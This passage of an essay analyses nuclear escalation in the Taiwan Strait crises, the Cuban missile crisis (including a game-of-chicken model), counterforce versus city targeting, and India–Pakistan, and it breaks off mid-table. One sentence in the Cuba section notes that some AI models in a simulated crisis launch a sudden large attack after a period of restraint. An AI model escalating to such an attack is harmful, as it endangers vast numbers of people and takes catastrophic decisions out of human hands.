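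The planners also warned that holding the atomic force back until an invasion had begun might lose the islands, so the plan favoured an early nuclear strike. The planners belonged to a service that wanted to use its atomic bombers, and they compared an atomic campaign only with the most demanding conventional one, a month of continuous bombing across the whole target list. A smaller conventional defence might have been possible, but they did not estimate what it would require.

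On 1 April, however, Eisenhower summed up the case against an all-out fight for the islands: a poor military position, little allied support, a divided public and possible damage to the economy. He would have preferred Chiang to evacuate the islands voluntarily, and was willing to send a division of Marines and more aircraft to Taiwan in return. *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Hoover)* (1955) records that the meeting reached no decision and that the United States might be drawn into a fight "whether it liked it or not". The crisis eased later that month, when Chinese premier Zhou Enlai offered to negotiate.

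### The second crisis, 1958

When the government restated its nuclear policy in 1956, it said American forces would use nuclear weapons in general war, and in smaller operations "as authorized by the President" (Wellerstein, 2020, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*). The wording made the president's control explicit but did little to give him other options.

On 23 August 1958 Communist batteries fired some 40,000 shells at Quemoy and began a blockade. Morton Halperin's RAND study *The 1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis* (1966), based on classified files and interviews, gives the fullest account of the American response. American officials in the region had assumed that they would use nuclear weapons against anything more than very light probing. On 25 August the Joint Chiefs advised that the first operations might have to be conventional for political reasons, but that stopping the Chinese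 quickly would eventually require atomic strikes on the mainland. The Pacific commander then ordered his subordinates to write a conventional annex to their existing plan.

Dulles and the Chiefs agreed on 2 September that defending Quemoy would ultimately take nuclear weapons, but that the United States should start without them. On 6 September Eisenhower authorised the Chiefs to use conventional forces against a major assault, but nuclear weapons only with his permission. He complained in his memoirs that Chiang and his own military had "almost hounded" him to delegate authority for immediate action, according to Consortium News' *Eisenhower Rejected Military Demands for Nuclear War on China* (2021).

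In public, Eisenhower indicated that he would not let Quemoy fall. American warships escorted Nationalist supply convoys to within three miles of the island, and Nationalist pilots with American missiles defeated the Communist air force in several battles. By late September the convoys had broken the blockade, and on 6 October China announced a ceasefire.

Halperin judged that the United States had come "fairly close" to using tactical nuclear weapons. In an interview with the National Security Archive (2021), a research group that publishes declassified documents, he went further, saying that only China's decision not to invade had prevented a nuclear war. He recalled that the Chiefs kept telling Eisenhower they could fight for only a few hours without nuclear weapons. But Eisenhower never faced an invasion, and the Chiefs had a reason to make the conventional option sound hopeless, since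 they were asking for freedom to use nuclear weapons.

### How much did the missing option explain?

The nuclear plans came early largely because conventional forces were weak, as Dulles and Radford said at the time. But the administration had let those forces stay small because it expected to use nuclear weapons, and Dulles regarded a full conventional capability as duplication. By the time of the crises, the budget choice made in 1953 had led to a shortage of bases and suitable aircraft that no president could correct in a few weeks.

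Weak conventional forces would have mattered less if officials had been willing to lose the islands. Eisenhower said in 1954 that Quemoy was important only psychologically. But Halperin shows that in 1958 officials assumed its fall would bring down Taiwan, and the National Security Council came to equate its loss with the collapse of the American position in the western Pacific. Halperin thought they exaggerated the consequences because these were so hard to estimate. Officials saw losing the islands as intolerable and had no option between conceding and nuclear weapons, so nuclear weapons looked necessary.

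Eisenhower's choices only partly fit this explanation. In 1955 he looked for a way to give up the islands on good terms, and lacking a middle option can push a state toward such concessions as well as toward escalation. In 1958 his government improvised a middle option from escorts, air cover and a hurried annex. This was enough to counter a blockade, but it is unknown whether it would have been enough against an invasion.

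Eisenhower may have been bluffing throughout. A book reviewed in The National Interest's *Gambling with the Fate of the World* suggests that he wanted Americans to believe in the danger so that the Soviets would too. But a good bluff would leave much the same documents as a real intention, and Halperin found that officials who had worked with Eisenhower in 1958 had little doubt that he was prepared to use nuclear weapons.

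Eisenhower's limit on large conventional wars was loose, since he authorised conventional fighting in 1958. He had made no promise against using nuclear weapons first, and he was threatening China, which did not yet have any. The case therefore shows nuclear threats replacing large conventional wars, but it doesn't show that a generally more restrained state escalates faster. China fired first in both crises, and US actions were much milder than US plans.

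### Flexible response and the case for the cheaper threat

The services drew opposite lessons from 1958. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, thought the country relied too heavily on nuclear weapons, while General Nathan Twining, who had succeeded Radford as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, disliked even the brief interest in conventional defence. Critics such as Taylor wanted forces that could meet an attack at its own level, so that a president would not have to choose between retreat and nuclear war. This became the strategy of flexible response under John F. Kennedy, who took office in 1961. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, re-equipped the armed forces for long conventional wars, as Halperin told the National Security Archive. This gave the president more options, but they did not rule out using nuclear weapons first.

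Defenders of the older policy could point out that it had worked. The Nationalists kept Quemoy and Matsu, and the United States avoided another Korean War without paying for an army that could fight one. A full conventional alternative would probably have been expensive, since by the Air Force's figures the campaign against China alone called for more fighter-bomber wings than the service had ready worldwide. Twining also feared that preparing for limited war would weaken deterrence. He insisted in a later discussion, according to notes published by the Office of the Historian, that the Russians must never think the United States would hold back its nuclear forces.

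It is harder to say how much the nuclear threat itself achieved. A Hudson Institute article credits the American show of resolve and military deployment in 1958 with confining China to the first stage of its plan. Halperin agreed that American moves after 23 August had deterred any larger attack, if China had planned one, but he also found that the Chinese had begun the shelling because they thought Washington might let Quemoy fall. Four years of threatened massive retaliation had not persuaded them otherwise. Warships and convoys helped change their minds, as did the nuclear threat, and the surviving American records are not enough to separate their effects. Most policymakers in Washington nevertheless concluded that nuclear threats had worked, so they had little reason to pay for alternatives before Kennedy took office.

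## The Cuban missile crisis: a case where restraint slowed the climb

Eisenhower's military chiefs had told him they could not fight for long over Quemoy without nuclear weapons. John F. Kennedy had more options in October 1962, when he learned that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. He could have bombed the sites or invaded the island, but he chose to stop ships at sea. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) retells the crisis from historians' accounts, many of which use records released since the Soviet collapse, and then models it as a game.

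### What each side would not accept, and would not do

Kennedy had warned publicly in September that he would not tolerate offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba. On 22 October he demanded on television that the Soviets stop shipping missiles and withdraw those already there. According to Dixit and colleagues, his government never seriously considered accepting the missiles. Its reasons were at least as much political as military. The Joint Chiefs thought the missiles changed the military balance substantially, while Defense Secretary McNamara thought they changed it "not at all". Kennedy feared that if he accepted the first missiles, more would follow, and that the Soviets would use them to force the Western powers out of West Berlin.

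Kennedy's limits are harder to pin down. He had made no pledge against using nuclear weapons first or against attacking Cuba. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that bombing without warning would be another Pearl Harbor, and the president's brother Robert supported him. The responsibility of starting something that might end in nuclear war weighed heavily on the president. But on 18 October he was still discussing a timetable for air strikes that weekend, so he was strongly reluctant but had not yet set a fixed limit.

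The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took his risks from a much weaker nuclear position. American reconnaissance had found only four operational missiles in the Soviet Union that could reach the United States. The forty or so shorter-range missiles meant for Cuba would have greatly strengthened his ability to strike the United States but still left him far behind. He planned to keep them secret until they were ready, then travel to New York and issue an ultimatum over Berlin. He gambled that Kennedy, who had seemed weak to him in 1961, would accept missiles already in place.

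Khrushchev had limits too. On 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, resolved not to let the crisis lead to war. It ordered its commander in Cuba to meet any attack with everything except nuclear weapons. It twice drafted orders that would have let him use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion but dropped them both times, so this limit might not have held if the United States had invaded.

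It is therefore not obvious which government was the more restrained. The case can still show whether reluctance made either of them escalate sooner.

### Air strike or quarantine

For the first two days, Kennedy's advisers, later called ExComm, seriously discussed only military attacks: a strike on the missile sites, a wider strike that included aircraft on the ground, and an invasion. McNamara had raised the idea of a blockade on 16 October, and it gained support from the 18th. It won a straw vote on the 20th, 11 to 6. Because a blockade legally required a declaration of war, the government called it a quarantine.

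Ball's objection to a surprise attack was one of three things that moved the civilians away from an air strike, and the only one that was restraint in the sense of ruling out an act. Another was the size of the strike. The Chiefs thought that hitting only the missile sites was so dangerous and ineffective that they would rather do nothing, and once the civilians understood that the military wanted a massive attack, more of them preferred the blockade. The lack of a limited military option had pushed officials towards nuclear plans in the Taiwan Strait, but over Cuba it pushed them towards the blockade because that smaller step was available.

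The third was the state of the missiles. Kennedy had reason to hurry because more missiles would be ready to fire with each week of construction. He kept the discovery secret for six days, partly so that the Soviets would not speed up the work. But the CIA judged that some of the missiles were already operational, and an attack might cause the Soviets to launch them at American cities. Striking and waiting had therefore both become more dangerous.

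The quarantine could keep new missiles out of Cuba but could not remove those already there. Kennedy saw this immediately and said the United States would be no better off "if they're just sitting there". His speech had set no deadline, although his advisers had discussed one of 48 to 72 hours. The case for restraint weakened as waiting became less useful, and by Thursday 25 October McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was calling a plateau "the most dangerous thing".

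### 27 October and the trade over Turkey

On Friday 26 October Khrushchev offered privately to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey. Dixit and colleagues think American mildness had emboldened him. The US Navy had let civilian ships through and had given the one freighter it boarded, the Marucla, only a cursory inspection, and the columnist Walter Lippmann had suggested the Turkish trade in print.

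Also on the 27th, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, after a local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Cuban gunners fired at other aircraft. Near the quarantine line, American crews confronted a Soviet submarine without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, firing it required three officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. In a more recent version, the captain mistook American flares for an attack and ordered the torpedo readied. A signalman stuck with his searchlight had delayed Arkhipov on his way below, so he saw the Americans signal an apology. He told the captain, who cancelled the order.

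Neither leader had chosen any of this. *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) attributes part of the danger to the switch from peacetime routine to crisis deployment, which put military units in situations that pushed both leaders towards the brink. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the quarantine began, and is said to have later put it at between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior official in one of the working groups, thought it was 1 per cent at most, reasoning that Khrushchev was so outgunned that he had to back down. He later decided that the senior officials had been right, because he had not known how far they were losing control.

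That Saturday ExComm planned an air strike for Monday or Tuesday and expected an invasion to follow. In the evening Robert Kennedy handed the Soviet ambassador a letter offering a deal. If the Soviets withdrew their missiles and bombers, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove its missiles from Turkey a few months later, provided that Moscow kept the Turkish part secret. The president wanted an answer within 12 to 24 hours. The Turkish missiles were obsolete, and Washington already wanted to replace them with a submarine, so the United States would lose little by removing them except prestige with an ally. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on Sunday morning, though he seems to have decided on it before he received the letter.

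### Who escalated, and who slowed down

The Soviet Union moved first, although Khrushchev could reply that American missiles had reached Turkey earlier. Secretly placing dozens of nuclear missiles within range of Washington was also a bigger step than stopping ships. The American quarantine was milder than anything ExComm had seriously considered in its first two days.

Both sides then slowed down. The Soviet ships with the most sensitive cargo stopped or turned back. In the second week Kennedy nearly always took the mildest option his advisers offered. It is impossible to say how much of the total risk each side added, because so much of it came from pilots, submariners and gunners whom neither leader fully controlled.

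The timetable of 18 October is the best evidence that restraint caused the delay on the American side. The Chiefs wanted a major air strike throughout, and a president who shared their view could have ordered one that weekend. Instead, Khrushchev had nine more days to find a way out. The cause is less clear on the Soviet side, where the Presidium may have decided against war because it abhorred war or because it would have lost.

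Restraint also had a drawback. If Dixit and colleagues are right about Khrushchev's second letter, the mild quarantine encouraged him to ask for more, and his demand hardened opinion in ExComm just as it was planning an air strike. Had the crisis lasted a few more days, a cautious government might have launched a sudden large attack once its patience ran out and a deadline passed, as the claim about restrained rivals predicts. Some AI models do much the same in a simulated crisis described later. But Kennedy offered a trade before the strike was due, and nobody knows whether he would have ordered the attack.

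Kennedy's caution may also have made it easier for Khrushchev to give way. A threat works only if the rival expects to be safe after complying, and the Joint Chiefs still wanted an air strike after Khrushchev announced his withdrawal. If Khrushchev had thought the Chiefs controlled American policy, he would have had little to gain by removing the missiles.

### A thirteen-day game of chicken

Dixit and colleagues model 16 to 28 October as a game of chicken with one round a day. Each day the United States and the Soviet Union separately decide whether to concede or hold out. If one side concedes alone, it loses L and its rival gains W. If both concede on the same day, each gets 0. If neither does, catastrophe occurs with that day's probability p and costs each side C, which may differ between them. Otherwise the game continues to the next day, when p is higher. The players cannot change p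 and can end the danger only by conceding.

Both sides know W and L, which are both set at 1. Each side knows how bad a catastrophe would be for itself, C, but knows only that its rival's C is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. For a tenth of possible players, catastrophe is less bad than losing, so they never concede.

In equilibrium there is a cut-off for each day, and a side concedes if its C is above it. To find the cut-offs, start from the last day and work backwards, looking each day for the player who is indifferent between conceding now and holding out for exactly one more day. If q is the probability that the rival concedes on a given day, and q′ the probability for the next day, the cut-off value of C satisfies

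−(1 − q)L = qW + (1 − q)[−pC − (1 − p)(1 − q′)L].

On 26 October, q is 0.227 and p is 0.5. A player who concedes loses 1 unless the rival concedes too, for an average payoff of −0.77. A player who holds out wins 1 with probability 0.227. If the rival doesn't concede, there is an even chance of catastrophe, and otherwise the player concedes on the 27th, when q′ is 0.214. For a player with a C of 1.80, holding out also averages −0.77, so 1.80 is the cut-off.

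| Date in October 1962 | Risk of catastrophe that day if neither side concedes | A side concedes if its C is above | Chance that each side concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.85 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 6% | 5.92 | 14% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.33 | 14% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.89 | 18% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.80 | 23% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.42 | 21% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.19 | 16% |

The players who most dread catastrophe drop out first, as is usually expected. As in Powell's auction, they concede well before the risk reaches their limit. A player with a C of 9.9, for example, has a limit of about 18 per cent but concedes on the first day, when the risk is only 1 per cent. If the Presidium in effect conceded on 22 October, its C was about 4.3, towards the tougher end of the range. Dixit and colleagues infer that either both governments were very hard-line or both underestimated the danger until the last two days.

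Dixit and colleagues put the probability of catastrophe over the thirteen days at nearly 60 per cent, but their daily figures imply only about 16 per cent, because in most plays of the game one side concedes before the worst days arrive. If both players hold out through 27 October, the daily risks combine to about 96 per cent. Neither real government had announced a concession by then, so either the world was extraordinarily lucky or the assumed risks are too high. The risks are informed guesses, as Dixit and colleagues say. The 100 per cent for 28 October looks especially doubtful, because it treats an American invasion plan as certain catastrophe.

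As in Powell's account, the crisis goes on because each side hopes the other will fold. We can learn little about unequal restraint from the model because both sides have the same W, L and range for C, and neither can choose a smaller step or a slower pace, as Kennedy did. Zagare's *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014) makes the broader objection that Schelling's explanation of the crisis does not fit the consensus history. The government's instructions to the Navy to enforce the quarantine gently also fit Reiter's view that leaders tried to control the risk.

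### Who wins nuclear crises

One crisis cannot show what usually happens, so political scientists have compared many. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its rival expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and will therefore run a greater risk of one. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which he counted as 52 pairings of a state with an opponent. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for states with the smaller one.

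Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, after studying more than 200 threats meant to make an adversary change its behaviour or give something up. The threats succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when nuclear states made them and more than 30 per cent when other states did.

The two sides then argued over method on the blog Duck of Minerva. Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that the side with more weapons had won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, about what chance would produce. They accused him of inflating his sample by counting participants instead of crises. They added that several of the victories he counted were cases of deterrence, such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, where the United States was defending the status quo, not trying to change it.

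Kroenig replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that the coin-toss comparison was misleading, because in many crises nobody wins. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 55 per cent of crises, and the state with the smaller one in 20 per cent. He is right about the coin toss, but these percentages represent only eleven crises and four, respectively. He also thought the distinction between deterring and compelling was too fine to matter much. Whether Kennedy was defending the status quo in Cuba or trying to change it depends on whether one dates it to just before or just after the missiles arrived. Kroenig also distrusted his critics' data, which implied that militarily weaker states make more successful threats than stronger ones.

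Both datasets may be poorly suited to the question. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) object that most cases in the datasets involve no nuclear threat. They found only ten threats since 1945 that demanded a change and were backed, openly or tacitly, by nuclear weapons. Three plausibly worked, including the one over Cuba. Downes and Glaser judge that both sides had some success there, whereas the data that Sechser and Fuhrmann cite record a clear American victory. They also argue that states which expect to lose usually leave a dispute early, so the states that remain are evenly matched and arsenal size no longer predicts the winner.

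Bell and Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, give another reason for the conflicting results. Crises differ in how well leaders can control them and in how much either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first, so an average across crises may not describe any of them. They also note that both sides are tempted to strike first when the nuclear balance is very unequal, the stronger to destroy the other's weapons and the weaker to use its own before it loses them.

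Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, go further and reject treating unique crises as interchangeable data points. In their reading, the leaders in these crises found nuclear superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. Kennedy's choices fit this reading better than they fit Kroenig's mechanism, because he had far more nuclear weapons than Khrushchev and still preferred the less risky of his two main options.

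Even if we knew for certain which side wins, we would not know which side escalates faster. The datasets compare arsenals, but a state with fewer weapons has not necessarily ruled out using them, and Khrushchev, who had fewer, moved first. The outcomes also don't show how the two sides reached them. Cuba would still count as an American victory if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites on 20 October and Khrushchev had then withdrawn what was left.

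## Refusing to target cities: how a moral limit can reward striking first

*Creeds and Contestation* (Dill and Sagan, 2025) recounts that in 1963 Defense Secretary McNamara told the president that 533 American warheads would go to urban industry and government targets in the Soviet bloc. He estimated that they would destroy 150 cities and kill 30 per cent of the population. The US government now says that it will not intentionally target civilians. Critics argue that this humane limit makes striking first more tempting.

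Countervalue targeting means threatening a rival's cities and economy so that it would lose too much by attacking. Counterforce targeting means aiming at the rival's forces instead, which can reduce the damage they do. A state can plan for both, as the United States did in 1963.

### How Washington ruled out cities

*Mischaracterizing U.S. Nuclear Deterrence Policy* (Trachtenberg, 2022) dates the American effort to avoid targeting cities to the mid-1970s. But the government long denied that the newer rules of war covered nuclear weapons, and it declared this when it signed a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that protects civilians from attack. In 1985 the Joint Chiefs opposed ratifying the protocol, partly because renouncing reprisals against civilians would "remove a significant deterrent".

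Military lawyers helped change this. In 1995 a lawyer at Strategic Command, which plans nuclear operations, told its senior staff that it was "flatly wrong" to think the law of armed conflict did not apply to them. General Robert Kehler, who oversaw a review of the targets between 2011 and 2013, told Dill and Sagan that in war-plan exercises "the lawyer was sitting next to me".

The Obama administration made the limit public in its 2013 employment guidance: "The United States will not intentionally target civilian populations or civilian objects." The first Trump administration kept to this in its 2020 employment report, according to *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy* (Soofer and Costlow, 2022). The Biden administration changed the promise slightly in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which a blog reproduced as *The United States has published its Nuclear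 Declaratory Policy* (2022). The review rules out intentionally targeting civilians "in violation of LOAC", the law of armed conflict. The government has long disputed that the law forbids reprisals against civilians, so a president could read the added words as leaving that option open.

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that all nuclear plans must be consistent with the law of armed conflict. It keeps counterforce targeting and says the guidance "does not rely on a counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach". Minimum deterrence means keeping only enough weapons to inflict terrible damage in reply to an attack.

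### The case for the limit

Trachtenberg traces the moral argument to the just-war tradition, which has forbidden intentional attacks on civilians for centuries. Sagan and Weiner (2021) argue in *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* that the law also forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, even in reprisal for attacks on American civilians, because states have widely accepted that ban and condemned the few governments that claimed an exception. They therefore consider minimum deterrence illegal.

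The law also limits attacks on military targets. Planners must weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage and use conventional weapons or the lowest nuclear yield possible. Complying is more practical now than in 1960, when half of the 600-kiloton warheads on American submarines would have landed more than 1.1 miles from their targets. A modern B61-12 bomb usually lands within 100 feet of its target, and crews can reportedly set its yield as low as 2 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's.

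Officers also have personal reasons to care whether an order is lawful. Sagan and Weiner quote General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, as saying that anyone who executes an unlawful order, including a nuclear one, could go to jail for life. Kehler feared that unlawful plans would make American threats less credible and cause hesitation at critical moments.

In *Legal, but Lethal*, Fetter and Glaser (2022) accept that attacking civilians would be horrible but think that refusing to target cities is dangerous. They argue that the law of war developed to moderate wars that were going to happen anyway, whereas the main task of nuclear strategy is to prevent a war. In their view, the most moral policy is the one that makes nuclear war least likely and keeps it as small as possible if it happens, even if that means threatening cities.

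### Why missiles reward an early strike

A city can be hit at any time, but a missile has to be hit before it is launched. Suppose a rival has 100 missiles, each able to destroy one city. A strike while they are still at their bases destroys 80 of them. A strike after the rival has dispersed them and begun to fire destroys 10. If war is certain, striking early means losing 20 cities instead of 90.

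War is rarely certain, so let p be the probability that the rival will attack if the state waits. Assume also that the rival would answer an early strike with everything it had left. Striking early then costs 20 cities and waiting costs 90p on average, so the early strike is less costly when

p > 20/90,

or about 22 per cent. Unlike the risk limits in earlier examples, this is a floor: the state strikes when the danger of waiting rises above it.

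A state willing to retaliate against cities can do so just as effectively later, provided enough of its own weapons survive. A state that will target only its rival's missiles can destroy 80 now but only 10 later, which gives it a reason to strike first.

However, a state willing to hit cities can still be tempted to strike first. If it had the same accurate weapons, an early strike would save it the same 70 cities. Refusing to target cities adds to the temptation only indirectly, by affecting which weapons a state builds and which attacks it can deter.

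A state that plans to retaliate against cities has less need for weapons that can destroy missiles. Suppose its rival has 100 missiles, each able to destroy one city, and the state could destroy only 10 of them whether it struck first or second. It would certainly lose 90 cities by striking first, and could lose no more than that by waiting. A state that has ruled out attacking cities has a reason to build a force that can destroy more missiles, because attacking missiles is the only threat it has left.

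A state that refuses to target cities may also find it harder to deter an attack. Suppose p is 10 per cent for a state that threatens cities and 30 per cent for one that threatens only the rival's remaining forces. By waiting, the first state would lose 9 cities on average and the second 27, while either would lose 20 by striking early. Even with identical weapons, the first state waits and the second strikes, because the limit has lowered the value of waiting.

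Fetter and Glaser describe how a rival might exploit the weaker threat. It could attack an isolated oil refinery, see the United States reply only against military forces, and then attack something larger. They worry more that large counterforce arsenals encourage each side to put its forces on alert early in a crisis, and to attack before the other side's forces are fully on alert.

The rival's leaders can make the same calculation. *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms reductions, argues that American plans to destroy Russian or Chinese missiles give those governments a reason to launch sooner. If the fear of losing 80 missiles raised p from 15 to 25 per cent, a state that had been better off waiting would now be better off striking.

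### Second strikes and hidden submarines

A state can target its rival's forces without striking first. Fetter and Glaser agree that the law allows a nuclear reply against military forces if it is proportionate and meant to deter further attacks. After a limited attack, a second strike would still have plenty of targets, because most of the rival's missiles would be unfired and its ports and airfields can't move. But the rival would expect the strike and could disperse its mobile missiles. Its leaders would also have to trust that the United States was keeping its weapons for a reply, since it could equally well use them to start a war.

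Submarines give the United States less reason to fire its weapons early for fear of losing them. The Defense Department keeps some at sea every day and says it does not rely on launching under attack to ensure a credible response. But if the United States waits, it still loses the chance to destroy the rival's missiles before they are launched.

The rival's own submarines weaken that incentive too. If the rival also has 200 missiles at sea that no strike can reach, an early strike leaves 220 and a late one 290, so striking early is better only if p exceeds 220/290, or about 76 per cent. Even this probably overstates the case for striking, because it treats losing 220 cities as much better than losing 290. If either loss would destroy the country beyond recovery, an early strike gains nothing. Fetter and Glaser make the same point about any state whose ability to inflict such damage is assured,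 and add that a careful reading of the law would forbid a large counterforce attack on it.

They doubt that planners would read the law so carefully. The United States tried for decades to develop the ability to limit damage, even when success looked unlikely, and newer technology may make mobile missiles easier to find. Leaders could still be tempted to strike early if they wrongly believed it would work.

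The limit may also be looser than it sounds. Dill and Sagan found two beliefs among the former officials they interviewed: that deterrence requires threatening the adversary's means of political control, and that it depends on the expectation of catastrophic civilian harm. The government interprets the law in ways that accommodate both. Sagan and Weiner object that if planners count on civilian deaths to deter, those deaths are no longer collateral. But a rival that expects to lose its cities anyway has nearly as much reason to hold back as one whose cities are explicitly threatened, so the looser limit should create less pressure to strike early. Dill and Sagan want the government to follow the law more strictly, and argue that clearly lawful threats would be more credible and might deter better.

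### China's smaller force

China has long had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, which has about 1,800 warheads ready for prompt delivery, according to the Arms Control Association. China's force is too small to disarm the United States. American planners have assumed that a small force deters effectively only by threatening cities, which is one reason they rejected minimum deterrence for themselves.

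A government in that position has little to gain by firing early at missiles, but it has to worry about losing its own. If an American strike destroyed 80 of its 100 missiles, it could still destroy 20 cities with the rest. It can wait if it trusts that this is enough to deter an attack, but otherwise it may want to fire before it loses them. China also pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, so it is more restrained about starting a nuclear war, while the United States is more restrained in what it says about targeting cities.

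China is now making its force harder to destroy. In 2024, the Defense Department described an "ambitious expansion" and a "nascent nuclear triad", meaning China can deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. Extra missiles on land have the same effect as the hidden submarines if the United States cannot target them all. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), analysts say American strategic forces will soon be too few to meet the traditional requirements for limiting damage. The build-up may alarm Washington, but it reduces what the United States would gain by striking early.

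Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, came close to accepting this in August 2026. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, he said, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that the review he is leading would give less weight to damage limitation and add options for using tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Some in Congress object that the United States needs superiority at the top of the escalation ladder to make threats lower down believable. But two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, wrote to the defense secretary in November that weapons leaders see as more usable would make nuclear war more likely (Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

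If the review turns out as reported, the United States could keep refusing to target cities while giving up much of its effort to destroy Chinese missiles before launch. The refusal would then no longer create the strongest incentive to strike early, but the new tactical options might create a different one, since Colby has not made clear whether they are meant for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one.

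### Doctrine without a crisis

The United States was aiming at Soviet forces long before it ruled out targeting cities, so the limit cannot have created counterforce. Fetter and Glaser say other causes are enough to explain the American commitment to counterforce, including the armed services' interest in advanced weapons and the habit of planning for the worst. They claim only that the law gives supporters of counterforce another good argument.

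Dill and Sagan's interviews support this more modest claim. The two conclude that the growing role of law hastened the adoption of a "counterforce only" posture and made it seem irreversible, though more precise weapons and stronger civilian control after the Cold War also contributed. Robert Soofer, who helped lead the first Trump administration's posture review, told them that Strategic Command would reject minimum deterrence because it required targeting cities. An official from the Biden review said that anyone who favoured countervalue targeting was seen as "a monster". These views make counterforce harder to abandon, but they do not show that any president would use it early.

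Fetter and Glaser name no crisis that escalated faster because of the limit, and Dill and Sagan consider the wider debate poorly grounded in history. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy faced pressure to strike the missiles before they were ready, but he waited, and American war plans still included cities then. A case would support the critics only if officials favoured striking earlier because they had ruled out retaliating against cities. Evidence of this would be hard to find even if it existed, because the war plans are classified.

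## India and Pakistan: a no-first-use state that strikes early with conventional weapons

Unlike the American limit on targeting cities, India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first can be studied through actual crises. India made the pledge in 1998 and has since had six serious crises with Pakistan, which has made no such pledge. In each of the last three, India struck targets on the Pakistani side within about two weeks of a terrorist attack, reaching deeper each time.

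### What each side has ruled out

After testing nuclear weapons in May 1998, India's government said it would not use them first against other nuclear-armed states, or at all against states without them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014). Under the official doctrine of January 2003, as summarized by the Prime Minister's Office (2003), India would use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, and the reply would be "massive". India therefore has conventional force below the nuclear threshold and a very large nuclear response above it, with no announced step in between.

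India's no-first-use pledge kept the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack, which the Arms Control Association identified at the time as a new caveat. Officials have also qualified or questioned the pledge. In 2010 Shivshankar Menon, then national security adviser, described the policy as no first use against non-nuclear states. Taken literally, that wording, discussed by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), would not cover Pakistan. Defence minister Manohar Parrikar asked in 2016 why India should bind itself, and Rajnath Singh, a later defence minister, said in 2019 that future policy would depend on circumstances. The government has not withdrawn the pledge, however, and the IANS news report *'We will not bow to nuclear blackmail'* (2026) still describes it as Indian policy.

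Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons first, which India has pledged not to do. Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, distinguishes three postures among regional nuclear powers. A state with a catalytic posture hopes that the danger of nuclear use will bring a powerful friend to its aid. A state with an assured retaliation posture plans to retaliate against a nuclear attack, and one with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first in response to a conventional attack. Pakistan switched from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998, while India kept to assured retaliation.

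In *Pakistan's Nuclear Posture*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, Narang writes that Pakistan would probably use nuclear weapons against Indian ground forces on Pakistani soil, at an unspecified but fairly early point in a conventional war. To make this threat believable, the army gives lower-level commanders custody of some weapons and some authority over them. India then has to worry about both a strike ordered from the top and one launched by an officer without orders.

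Pakistan's threshold is unclear, partly on purpose. General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw the nuclear programme, told two visiting physicists in early 2002 that Pakistan would use the weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake. Pakistan later developed the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 km, and adopted what it calls full spectrum deterrence, which covers threats from the battlefield upwards.

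### From Kargil to Operation Sindoor

Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, describes all six crises in detail in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. The record below is based on his dates and figures. The Line of Control divides Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir.

| Crisis | Trigger | Days until India acted | India's targets | Pakistan's reply | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
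| 1999, Kargil | Pakistani troops seized heights on India's side of the line | No clear starting date; India approved air power on 24 May | Intruders, on India's own side only | Denied its army's role; shot down aircraft | Pakistan withdrew under international pressure; fighting ended 26 July |
| 2001–02 | Militants attacked parliament on 13 December | No strike; reserves took over a month to mobilise | None across the line, apart from artillery fire | Mobilised faster; tested missiles | American mediation; tension eased in June 2002 |
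| 2008, Mumbai | Ten gunmen killed 174 people in November | No strike | None | Arrested militant leaders | Diplomatic pressure on Pakistan |
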